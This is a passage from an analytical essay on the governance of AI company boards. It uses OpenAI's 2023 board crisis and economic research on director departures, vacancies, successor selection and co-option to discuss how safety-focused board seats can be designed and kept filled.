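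Both accounts could be true, because Hoffman's conflict was real regardless of who raised it. But a chief executive who decides which conflicts are disqualifying can cite a legitimate one to remove an inconvenient director while keeping a friendly director with a similar conflict. The independent directors should make that decision and record their reasons.

### Why people who know AI acquire conflicts

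Hoffman's difficulty was not unusual. Fortune (2023) described similar overlaps at three large technology companies. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, the investor Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's, and John Doerr, chair of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, sat on Alphabet's. Doerr had stepped back from new investments more than seven years earlier, yet Alphabet still had to tell its shareholders that Kleiner Perkins and one of Alphabet's own funds had invested in the same medical imaging company.

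People learn how frontier AI works mostly by building it, funding it or selling products based on it, and each of these gives them a financial interest. They could sell their shares and give up their other roles, but the field changes so quickly that their knowledge would soon be out of date. Conflicts also grow even when a director does nothing. A start-up that bought OpenAI's tools one year may compete with OpenAI the next, and a director's own employer may become a customer. The field is also small, so directors' friends and spouses work for competitors, as happened to Holden Karnofsky.

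Directors who know business rather than AI can also have conflicts of interest. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* cites watchdog groups that say three OpenAI directors, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, run businesses that buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its commercial activity. The board nevertheless classed all three as independent, and D'Angelo sits on its Safety and Security Committee. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave mainly academics, retired people and former officials. Some would make excellent safety directors, but the pool is small, and AI companies keep trying to hire from it.

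A company that gives a board seat to an AI expert therefore needs to plan for conflicts of interest from the first day. It can ask the director every few months for a list of investments and outside work, decide in advance which ties call for recusal and which for resignation, and keep a possible successor informed enough to start quickly.

### What research on departures has found

Economists have studied departures mainly at large listed companies, using financial outcomes. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed 23,035 independent directorships at 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010, of which 7,154 ended with the director leaving. Many of these directors had reached retirement age, so the economists built a statistical model to estimate each director's chance of staying another year, based on the director's age, other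 jobs and attendance and the company's results. They classed about 30% of the departures as surprises because the model had put the director's chance of staying above 75%.

In an average year, 18.8% of the companies had at least one bad event, meaning a correction of irregular accounts, a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, a badly received takeover or an extreme fall in the share price. In the year after a director's surprise departure, the probability of such an event was about three percentage points higher. The probability of a lawsuit, which averaged 3.8%, was 0.9 points higher. Expected departures were not associated with similar increases.

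Bad events might follow a director's departure because the company has lost a good director, or because the director saw trouble coming and left. Fahlenbrach and his colleagues separated these explanations by looking at 124 departures caused by death, which are not a response to coming trouble. Bad events as a whole were not significantly more common after these deaths, so they concluded that directors mostly leave in anticipation of trouble. The evidence is not decisive, because a modest effect would be hard to detect with only 124 deaths, and there was some sign that extreme falls in the share price did become more likely.

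Share prices on the day of a sudden death can show how much investors value a director. When a director resigns and the price falls, investors may be reacting to the loss or to whatever they suspect caused the resignation. Investors learn nothing about the company's prospects from a fatal heart attack. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, used this method on US deaths from 1994 to 2007. According to a summary by HKUST (2011), a university in Hong Kong, the sample had 229 sudden deaths, 108 of them of independent directors, and prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died. That was about $35 million for a company of average size in the study.

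Some directors mattered much more than others. The fall was larger if the director had chaired the board, served on the audit committee or held the swing vote. If the current chief executive had appointed the director, the price change was 1.8 percentage points less negative, a difference bigger than the average fall. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that the median price change was indistinguishable from zero, so a minority of important directors accounted for the average fall. Fogel, Ma and Morck, in *Powerful Independent Directors*, likewise found a significant loss of value only after the sudden deaths of directors with powerful social networks. They think such directors get better information and have more credibility when they challenge a chief executive. A company could therefore replace a safety director with someone equally qualified on paper and still lose a good deal of oversight.

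Even sudden deaths are imperfect experiments. *The Value of Independent Directors* (2008), an early draft by Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, excluded deaths from cancer, suicide and complications of surgery, but in a third of the remaining cases, news reports called the death sudden or unexpected without giving a cause. A death may also change how executives behave for reasons unrelated to oversight. A Rice University study of the deaths of 296 independent directors, reported by McKnight's Senior Living, found that companies made almost 4% fewer acquisitions after such a death than companies without one. The researchers suggest that the death may have reminded chief executives of their own mortality.

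A bigger limitation for AI is that share prices measure expected returns to shareholders. If a director blocks a profitable model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, most of the people she protects own no shares in the company. Investors might bid the price up when she leaves, even though the public is less safe. A price can reflect safety only where an accident would cost the company money through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, and the worst accidents could do far more damage than a company could pay for. There are also too few frontier AI companies to test whether surprise departures predict safety failures. The finding about anticipation gives outsiders a reason to ask questions when a safety director leaves unexpectedly, but they can't conclude from it that something is wrong.

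### Do public resignations help?

Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, compared 52 outside directors whose resignations were reported in the financial press between 1990 and 2003 with 52 who left quietly. Those who left quietly were mostly retired and in their mid-sixties. The directors whose resignations were reported were eight to ten years younger and had more of their careers left to protect. About half of them said they were too busy, and the rest criticised management or cited another problem at the company.

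In Dewally and Peck's study, the directors who publicly criticized their companies when they left tended to be finance professionals who had served on audit or pay committees. Their companies had falling sales, weak boards and signs that managers were inflating earnings. Over the next six months, the companies' share prices beat the market and management changes became more frequent. Dewally and Peck conclude that public criticism puts useful pressure on a board, though directors may speak up mainly to protect their own reputations. The evidence for speaking out is encouraging but not strong, because it rests on about 26 critics and struggling companies often replace their managers anyway.

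When Helen Toner left OpenAI's board in November 2023, she explained the board's actions publicly but only in general terms. She wrote that the decision to dismiss Altman was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not about slowing OpenAI's work. Six months later, she gave specific examples on The TED AI Show, a podcast, including that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. By then, a new board was in place and the review of the dismissal was complete. The same details might have influenced employees and investors in November 2023, when they were still choosing sides.

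### What a departing director must and may disclose

When a director leaves a company listed in the United States, the company must report the departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days, under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. If there was no disagreement, the company need only report the departure and its date. If the director resigned or refused to stand again because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must also list the director's committee positions and briefly describe the circumstances. It must give the director a copy, and if the director replies with a letter disputing the account, the company must file the letter within two business days.

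The rule applies to disagreements that an executive officer knows about, so a director who wants her objection on the public record should put it in writing before she leaves. Few directors do. Eckstein and Granov examined 3,825 resignations at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024 and found only four that the company attributed to a disagreement. In some of those four cases the dispute was already public, so investors learned little new. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company reported no disagreement, but journalists later described his objections to its focus on the metaverse. Directors may keep quiet because they fear being sued or want other board seats, and they often like their colleagues. A filing that mentions no disagreement is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

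Item 5.02 covers Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, but only their directors, so it does not cover the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board. OpenAI, which filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, could have a similar gap. Listing OpenAI Group PBC would bring its directors under the rule, but Kolter and Christiano, who serve on the safety committee, are only observers there. Either could resign over an unsafe release without triggering a report.

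Private companies and nonprofits have no equivalent duty to explain a departure. A nonprofit's annual tax return lists its directors, but it may appear nearly a year after the period it covers and doesn't include the reasons for any departure. OpenAI has one extra safeguard, according to Obsolete: its 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require members of the Foundation's board to meet with the attorneys general's offices twice a year. Before leaving, a safety director could ask to report to those offices, which have the power to act on what they hear.

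A director's duty to protect company secrets continues after she resigns, and a contract may also bar her from criticising the company. She can usually state publicly that she disagreed and name the general subject, provided she has signed nothing that forbids it. She usually cannot disclose test results, security weaknesses or legal advice, and publishing some of them could be dangerous as well as unlawful. Federal rules bar companies from stopping people who want to report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but an unsafe model does not necessarily involve such a violation. A director should settle these terms before joining, when she has more bargaining power.

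### What an exit report should contain

A useful exit report has a short public part and a longer confidential one. In the public part, the director gives the date, the committees she served on, and whether she left because of a conflict, a disagreement or something else. If there was a disagreement, she names the type of decision involved, such as the release of a model or the budget for testing. She also says whether anyone asked her to leave. Hoffman's announcement didn't include this, so readers couldn't tell from it whether to believe Semafor's report.

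The confidential part is for the successor and the remaining independent directors. It should list each pending safety decision, every condition the board placed on a past release, and any information request that executives have not answered. It should also record her dissenting votes and the subjects from which she recused herself, because her successor may need to reexamine those subjects. It should explain how information reached her, which is the item most easily forgotten. In the earlier example, the engineer received raw test results every Friday, and one line naming the head of testing would have let her successor ask for the same email.

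The company should write a departing director's duty to report into her terms of appointment, since a director who leaves in anger or under pressure may otherwise have little reason to help. She should finish the report before her resignation takes effect, while she can still see the records. Executives should be able to correct factual errors in a written reply, but not edit the report. If she believes the remaining board is part of the problem, she needs someone outside it to receive the report, such as an attorney general if the company is a charity, or a trust that elects the directors.

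## Counting votes while seats are empty

An exit report helps only once the board has elected someone to read it. Until then, the empty seat changes which decisions the remaining directors can reach. A group that would lose a vote on a full board may win it when seats are empty. A vacancy can also leave an even number of directors who deadlock. Both seem to have happened at OpenAI in 2023.

### From nine directors to six

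OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left by July, and nobody replaced them. The six who remained were Sam Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. The table shows how those four would have fared at each board size if every director attended and all the others opposed them.

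| Directors in office | Votes needed | Result for the four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine, at the start of 2023 | Five | They lose 4–5 |
| Eight, after Hoffman left | Five | They tie 4–4, so the motion fails |
| Seven, after Zilis left in March | Four | They win 4–3 |
| Six, after Hurd left in July | Four | They win 4–2 |

Hoffman's departure cut the board from nine members to eight, but a majority still required five votes. Zilis's departure lowered the threshold to four. It stayed at four after Hurd left, but four members would now outnumber the rest by two instead of one.

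In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after Altman's dismissal, Loeber argues that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. A seventh director loyal to Altman could not have blocked the vote alone, though two more loyal directors would have forced a tie. A seventh director might still have persuaded a colleague to vote differently or warned Altman. It is also not certain that the departed directors would have backed him. Zilis testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that several incidents had made her doubt Altman's candour, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. One was a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. They had disclosed the interest and did not vote, but she thought the deal came "out of left field".

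The best evidence that the vacancies mattered is Sutskever's sworn deposition from October 2025. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it "was not feasible". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about through "a sequence of rapid departures". He could not remember who had left.

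### The deadlock over new directors

While four of the six directors were moving towards dismissing Altman, the board could not agree on whom to add. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), an account of the evidence unsealed before the trial, reports that the board had considered four AI safety specialists: Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley; Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy; and Paul Christiano. Christiano eventually joined in September 2026, according to *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (Axios, 2026).

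Toner testified that Altman stalled on filling the empty seats and "generally proposed candidates with more of a commercial startup background". McCauley named one of them, Bret Taylor. She recalled that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor, who may himself have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Hurd's seat may have stayed empty partly because Altman hoped to give it back to him. According to Toner, Altman expected Hurd to return and wanted to donate several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign, but dropped the idea when the three outsiders objected.

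Removing a director changes the balance of votes, just as adding one does. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, because his company, Quora, sold a chatbot service called Poe that ran on models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner was surprised, because the directors had already agreed that a conflict was excessive only if someone was closely involved with a company training its own rival models. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo, since he had become a more active overseer. Brockman confirmed part of this in his testimony. According to *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, he said he had supported D'Angelo's removal, or at least his partial recusal, and had also supported Toner's removal.

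Toner came under pressure in October 2023, after she co-wrote a paper that cited criticism of OpenAI's safety record. Removing her would have taken four of the board's six votes. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported her leaving, so Altman and Brockman could perhaps count on three votes, including their own. The fourth had to come from D'Angelo or McCauley. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously go. If D'Angelo had believed that, he would have thought a majority already supported removing Toner.

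The evidence of a dispute over candidates is sworn testimony, but it comes from two directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and Toner agreed that the board was deadlocked after a lawyer suggested that word to her. No tally of votes on any candidate has become public. The usual explanation for the deadlock is a 3–3 split, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on one side and the outside directors on the other. Electing a director takes five votes on a board of nine (56%) but four on a board of six (67%).

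But that explanation doesn't fully account for Sutskever, who already wanted Altman gone and whose vote would have let the outsiders elect a safety specialist 4–2. Perhaps he disliked the candidates, or perhaps nobody wanted to force a vote against the chief executive. In the second case, giving the chair a casting vote would have made no difference.

### The dismissal and the bylaws

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes bylaws from January 2016. They limited the board to seven directors, so OpenAI presumably amended them before the board grew to nine, and other rules may also have changed by 2023.

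Under the 2016 bylaws, four directors out of six made a quorum, and three of those four could pass a motion. The president or any two directors could call a special meeting, but every director was entitled to notice, at least forty-eight hours ahead if it was given by phone or email. Brockman wrote afterwards that he had not known about the meeting to dismiss Altman, according to Fortune (2023). If the notice rule still applied, that meeting was open to challenge. The board could act without a meeting only if every director consented in writing, which Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to do.

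The bylaws contained a way around this. They also made each director a "member" of the nonprofit, and the directors elected and removed one another as members. Members could act by written consent of a bare majority, without a meeting or advance notice. Four of the six could therefore sign a consent removing Altman and Brockman from the board. Those four would then be the whole board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent.

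The Verge (2026) reports that on 16 November 2023, the day before the announcement, the four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. This is consistent with the board acting in writing. But according to accounts from the time, Brockman lost his seat shortly after Altman's dismissal. The order matters because four signatures are not unanimous while six directors hold office.

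OpenAI's original charter, filed with the same form, also contradicted the bylaws by providing that the nonprofit would have no members. In Delaware, a charter prevails over bylaws, so Altman's lawyers could have raised the contradiction unless OpenAI had fixed it. Anyone who designs a board seat should check that the two documents agree.

### How the settlement came about

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call on Friday 17 November. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about this, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the idea fell through quickly because of practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other.

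OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, an outcome the executives considered contrary to its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday the directors had agreed in principle to step down but refused to do so officially while they vetted possible successors. Altman wanted existing directors removed as a condition of his return.

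On Monday Sutskever changed sides, saying that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 staff threatened to leave, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

Text messages filed in court and published by GeekWire show how the parties settled on the new board. Altman proposed Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked if he could phone Summers that night.

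OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor became chair. Altman and Microsoft had no vote on the new directors, but they discussed each candidate and had considerable influence over the result. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could make disinterested decisions about Altman. The old directors did gain something, since D'Angelo kept his seat and Altman had to wait until March 2024 for one. According to Fortune (2023), the three-man board was then to choose a larger one, on which both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats.

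The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to Legal60's *Lessons From OpenAI*, the firm interviewed former directors and executives, analysed more than 30,000 documents, and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. In the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also faulted them for acting on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

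McCauley's testimony suggests that the finding about safety was rather narrow. She agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision, and three of them were about safety reviews: a claim that reviewers had approved three changes to GPT-4, a test in India that went ahead without review, and a claim that the lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review. The directors' complaint was about candour, as WilmerHale found, but much of that complaint concerned candour about safety.

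### Too few votes, or too little leverage?

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to Local News Matters. The safety-minded directors may have lost their seats because they had too few votes, or because staff and investors could threaten to ruin the company, in which case no number of votes would have kept them on the board.

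On Monday 20 November 2023, OpenAI's board had four directors, because Altman and Brockman were no longer on it. Sutskever had changed his mind, but D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a quorum and a majority. They could have rejected Altman's terms and elected any of the safety specialists from their earlier list. Instead, within two days they accepted a settlement under which two of them lost their seats.

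Leverage explains this much better. Employees owned stakes in a company valued at $80 billion to $90 billion, and *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* points out that their protest would have meant more if they had not stood to profit. Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere else to work. Heath reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put the cost of paying employees for their shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Investors had no formal say in the nonprofit's decisions, but OpenAI could not train its models without their money. The directors might have ended up in full legal control of an organisation with almost no staff. Sutskever said he changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

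The number and quality of directors can also affect leverage. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had written the directors a 52-page memo about Altman that relied heavily on screenshots from Murati, and he did not think to check her accounts with the other people named. A full board with a few experienced members might have investigated first or chosen something short of dismissal. Staff might also have found it harder to disregard such a board as a handful of outsiders. This is speculation, and a fifth or sixth vote to dismiss Altman would not have made Microsoft's offer less attractive.

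Leverage also depends on the decision. Seven hundred people may threaten to resign over a popular chief executive, but they are unlikely to do so because the board wants another month of testing, so votes matter on decisions like that. The earlier failure to add a safety specialist therefore seems to have come from a lack of votes, or from unwillingness to call a vote, while Toner and McCauley lost their seats in November mainly because they lacked leverage.

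### Rules for an empty seat

A company can make it less likely that a depleted board will have to take its most dangerous decisions, though no voting rule can stop employees from resigning. The simplest method is a deadline for filling empty seats, such as a bylaw that gives directors ninety days. A deadline makes directors hurry, which favours whoever already has a candidate, often the chief executive. There also needs to be a consequence for missing the deadline, because a deadlocked board can otherwise let it pass.

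A named alternate can take over faster. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let the board choose alternates who could replace an absent or disqualified committee member at a meeting. The alternates had to be directors already, so this keeps a safety committee working but adds no vote to the board. For the board itself, those who elect directors can agree on a successor in advance and elect that person when the seat becomes vacant. Somebody must then keep the successor briefed and free of conflicts for years, even though the successor may never be needed, and the company may have to pay for that.

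Holdover terms keep a director in office until a successor arrives. The 2016 bylaws had them, but they apply when a term expires, not when a director resigns, so they would not have kept Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd on the board. A delayed resignation could have. Under either arrangement, a conflicted or tired director may stay on, and colleagues who want to keep that director have a reason to delay electing a successor.

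If OpenAI had required major decisions to win a majority of all nine seats, filled or not, dismissing Altman would have taken five votes, and the motion would have failed with four. Removing Toner would also have been harder. But Altman and Brockman could have blocked any major decision while the three seats were empty, which would have given them a reason to keep those seats empty. The election of new directors would have to be exempt from this rule, or the deadlock would get worse.

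What happens when a vote fails also matters for safety. If a model is released unless the board stops it, and stopping it takes five votes, two of six directors can keep the release going. A company that wants caution should require five votes to release the model and let an ordinary majority halt it.

OpenAI has since adopted a higher threshold of its own, though it applies whether or not seats are empty. Since October 2025, dismissing the chief executive has required two-thirds of the non-employee directors of OpenAI Group PBC, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites an analysis by Musk's expert witness, David Schizer of Columbia Law School. Before that, it required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. With six non-employee directors, two-thirds is four, the same as a simple majority, but with seven it is five, one more than a simple majority.

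The remaining option is a neutral appointer, an outside person or institution that fills a seat if the board fails to. A charter can provide for one as a milder remedy than the custodian Delaware courts can already appoint for a deadlocked corporation. Courts can appoint a custodian only in serious cases, such as when a division among directors threatens the business with irreparable injury.

Suppose OpenAI's charter had let the head of a scientific academy fill any seat that stayed empty for ninety days. That person would have filled Hoffman's and Zilis's seats by late June 2023, and the seat Hurd left in July by October. The board would then have had nine members in November, with five votes needed for a majority. Sutskever and the outside directors would have needed one of the three newcomers to vote with them, while Altman and Brockman would have needed all three.

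The dismissal would then have depended on people whom neither side had chosen. They might well have asked for the inquiry that WilmerHale later found had not taken place. But the appointer would have picked a third of the board, perhaps while knowing little about AI, and a faction that expected to like the appointer's choices would have had good reason to let the ninety days run out. The charter can limit these risks by stating the qualifications for each seat and by having the board agree on a shortlist before anyone leaves.

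## Choosing the successor

To replace a director, a company writes down what the new director should be able to do, searches for candidates, has a small group pick a nominee, checks the nominee for conflicts of interest, and holds a vote of the directors or shareholders. Outsiders usually see only the vote, and by then the people who handled the earlier steps have often narrowed the choice to one candidate.

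### Who can tilt each step

Whoever writes the role description can rule out most candidates before any are named. Suppose the departing director was an engineer who could tell a strong test of a model from a weak one. If the new description requires experience running a global company, it will exclude almost every safety researcher. Chief executives often help to write these descriptions because they know what the business lacks. For a safety seat, the independent directors should write the description themselves, starting from the departing director's exit report and a list of what the board will be unable to check without her.

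Directors look for candidates by asking their friends and colleagues, or the company pays a search firm, which will want to please the executive who hired it. AI safety is a small field, so one well-connected person could suggest every candidate. The independent directors can widen the search by hiring the firm themselves and asking universities, government testing offices and the company's critics for names.

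A chief executive with no formal power over the nomination can still influence it by delaying it, as Toner testified that Altman did in 2023. The conflict check also leaves room for favouritism, because almost every candidate who knows AI has some tie to the industry and somebody has to decide which ties matter.

Shareholders of a listed company usually receive a list with one candidate for each seat, and they almost always elect everyone on it (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014, *Co-opted Boards*). The chief executive will at least have approved the list. On a self-perpetuating board, the sitting directors, who may include the chief executive, elect the newcomer. Altman held one of the eight votes on the OpenAI Foundation's board when it added two directors in July 2026.

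### Who should do the choosing

| Who chooses | Advantage | Risk to safety oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Knows the business and can persuade busy people to join | The new director owes the seat to the person she has to check |
| Nominating committee of independent directors | Keeps the chief executive out of the formal decision | The chief executive may still supply the names |
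| Departing director | Knows the work and which safety questions are still open | May choose a friend, or may be leaving because of a conflict |
| Outside body | Owes the chief executive nothing | May know little about the company, or owe its own members' places to it |

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, used American data from 1994 to 1996 to test whether chief executives should have a role in choosing directors. They counted a chief executive as involved if he sat on the nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" ones, who do not work for the company but have some other tie to it, such as a consulting contract. When these companies appointed an independent director, their share prices reacted less favourably. Investors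 seem to have doubted that a formally independent director would challenge the chief executive who had picked her. Shivdasani and Yermack also reported, in an earlier version of the paper, that independent directors at these companies more often sat on many other boards, which would leave them less time for this one.

The comparison can't show how much it helps to take the chief executive off the nominating committee, because a chief executive powerful enough to sit on it in the 1990s might have got friendly directors anyway. American stock exchanges have since required most listed companies to give nominations to independent directors, but the chief executive can still suggest names and meet the candidates.

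OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require OpenAI Group PBC to have a nominating committee of independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics that includes the litigator Tyler Whitmer, could find no public confirmation that the committee existed or of who sat on it. This may matter less than it would at another company, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation's board selects its own members, and that selection matters more, but the coalition lists no equivalent requirement for it.

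A departing director can give useful advice about a successor but is poorly placed to make the choice alone. Holden Karnofsky reportedly invited Toner to take his place at OpenAI, and she turned out to be an active overseer. But he was leaving as his wife helped to found a competitor, which could have given him a conflict of interest in choosing his successor. If an outside body chooses directors, as the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board do, those directors don't owe their seats to the chief executive, but someone still has to choose the members of that body.

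A committee of independent directors should probably choose who fills a safety seat, taking written advice from the departing director and giving an outsider the right to add candidates. The chief executive can comment on the finalists, provided the committee records the comments.

### Why success gives a chief executive influence

Independent directors might be expected to resist a chief executive who wants friendlier colleagues for them. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach explained why they often give way in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). They treat the make-up of the board as the result of a bargain, which unfolds as follows:

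1. The chief executive runs the company for a while, and its results give everyone an estimate of his ability.
2. He and the directors bargain over his pay and over who will fill the vacancies. He wants directors who won't look too closely, and they want to keep their independence.
3. The directors decide whether to look into his performance more closely, which costs them time and effort. More independent directors are more willing to do it.
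4. If they find something bad enough, they replace him.

His bargaining power in the second step depends on how much better he seems than his likely replacement. Let *a* be his estimated ability and *r* the replacement's. If the two are equal, the directors lose nothing by letting him go and have no reason to concede anything. As good results raise *a*, the company stands to lose more, *a* − *r*, if he leaves, and he can claim some of that difference by getting friendlier directors appointed. If investors would value a company at $10 billion under him and $9 billion under anyone else, its directors may well accept a colleague they don't much like to avoid losing $1 billion. They also have less reason to investigate him, since they are unlikely to find anything that would lower *a* below *r*.

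The two economists list the model's eight predictions in their 2003 survey, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*. One is that a board becomes less independent the longer a chief executive stays, and another is that independent directors are more likely to join after bad results. They found strong evidence for five of the eight and knew of no tests of the other three. They also warn that a simple correlation between a company's results and who joins its board is hard to interpret, because the results and the board affect each other.

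*CEO-board dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2020) covers a much longer period, using American data from 1920 to 2011. Board independence rose when the chief executive changed and then fell during the new executive's tenure, faster after good results, as the model predicts. But the paper describes the effect of tenure as economically small, much smaller than the tendency of boards to stay as they were. This is encouraging for anyone designing a safety seat, because it suggests that a board that starts out independent will lose its independence slowly unless something drastic happens.

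In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to follow him out. Replacing him then became a much worse option for the board, because any new chief executive would have had hardly anyone to manage. Altman got the three-man board he had proposed.

Hermalin and Weisbach's bargain can be reasonable for shareholders, who give up some oversight and keep a talented chief executive. It looks worse for safety, because the people an accident would harm have no part in the bargain. The results that strengthen a chief executive's position are also mostly revenue and successful products, so one who releases models quickly gains a say over who will be able to slow him down.

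### Counting directors who arrived later

Outsiders seldom learn who proposed a director, but they can usually find out when she joined. Coles and colleagues built their measure on that date. A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office, whether or not stock exchange rules would call her independent:

Co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ board size

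They measured co-option at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. The average board had about ten members and a co-option of 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.32. About 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but a board's percentage of independent directors had almost no correlation with its co-option. A board could therefore look very independent in its filings and still consist mostly of people who had joined under the chief executive.

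Coles and colleagues mainly tested whether boards dismissed chief executives when the company's shares did badly. Companies rarely admit to dismissing anyone, so the researchers used a rough rule and counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. The link between poor returns and forced departure weakened by almost two-thirds when co-option rose one standard deviation above its average, and it nearly vanished on a fully co-opted board. Companies with more co-option also paid their chief executives more, without a matching increase in how closely pay followed performance, and spent more on buildings and equipment. The usual measure of board independence, the percentage of independent directors, explained little of this.

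Co-option grows with a chief executive's time in office, so the measure might only reflect long tenure. Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that tenure explained, and the result for dismissals held. They also used the stock exchange rules that followed a 2002 law on corporate fraud. These rules required companies without a majority of independent directors to appoint some, which raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's performance. The results were broadly similar, which makes a causal effect more likely, but the rules changed several things about boards at once, so this test cannot fully isolate the effect of co-option.

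None of this evidence measures safety. A board that is slow to dismiss a chief executive over poor returns might still stop a dangerous release, perhaps because that is a much smaller step. But both decisions require directors to tell the chief executive that he is wrong, so I expect a board that is reluctant to make one to be reluctant to make the other.

### How nonprofits find directors

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with no shareholders, so the studies of listed companies only partly apply to it. Francie Ostrower's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007), an Urban Institute survey of more than 5,100 organisations, provides the broadest evidence on nonprofits. About seven in ten found it difficult to recruit directors. Boards that cared whether a recruit was a friend or acquaintance of existing members tended to be less active in most of their duties. Boards on which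 the chief executive had a vote, as Altman does, tended to be less active in some areas, including financial oversight. These are correlations, and most of the organisations were small charities with far less money and far fewer potential candidates than OpenAI.

A founder often has even more influence than an ordinary chief executive because the founder recruited the early directors and gave the organisation its purpose. Nonprofit specialists call the resulting dependence founder's syndrome, and Stephen Block and Steven Rosenberg examined the power and privilege behind it in a 2002 article. Sam Altman is both a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI.

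Term limits are a common remedy for boards that never change. Most respondents to the *Leading with Intent* surveys by BoardSource, an organisation that advises nonprofit boards, have them, typically two terms of three years. But if the limit doesn't cover the chief executive, then six years after he takes office every director who joined before him has left, and co-option reaches 100% apart from his own seat. A six-year limit would have removed D'Angelo from OpenAI's board in 2024. A board that wants term limits should stagger them and consider letting one director who joined before the chief executive stay longer.

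### Co-option on the OpenAI Foundation's board

Altman has been chief executive since 2019, according to BTW Media's *Who is on the OpenAI board of directors*. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined in July 2026 and Paul Christiano in September, bringing the number of directors to eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page published in October, also gives a total of eleven.

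D'Angelo joined in 2018, and Altman had been on the board since the early years. The other nine directors joined after Altman became chief executive, so co-option is nine out of eleven, or 82%. This figure depends on how one counts Altman, who lost his seat in November 2023 and regained it in March 2024.

| Method | Co-opted directors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman counted as an early director | 9 of 11 | 82% |
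| Altman counted from his return to the board in 2024 | 10 of 11 | 91% |
| Outside directors only | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Outside directors only, with Altman's tenure restarted in November 2023 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

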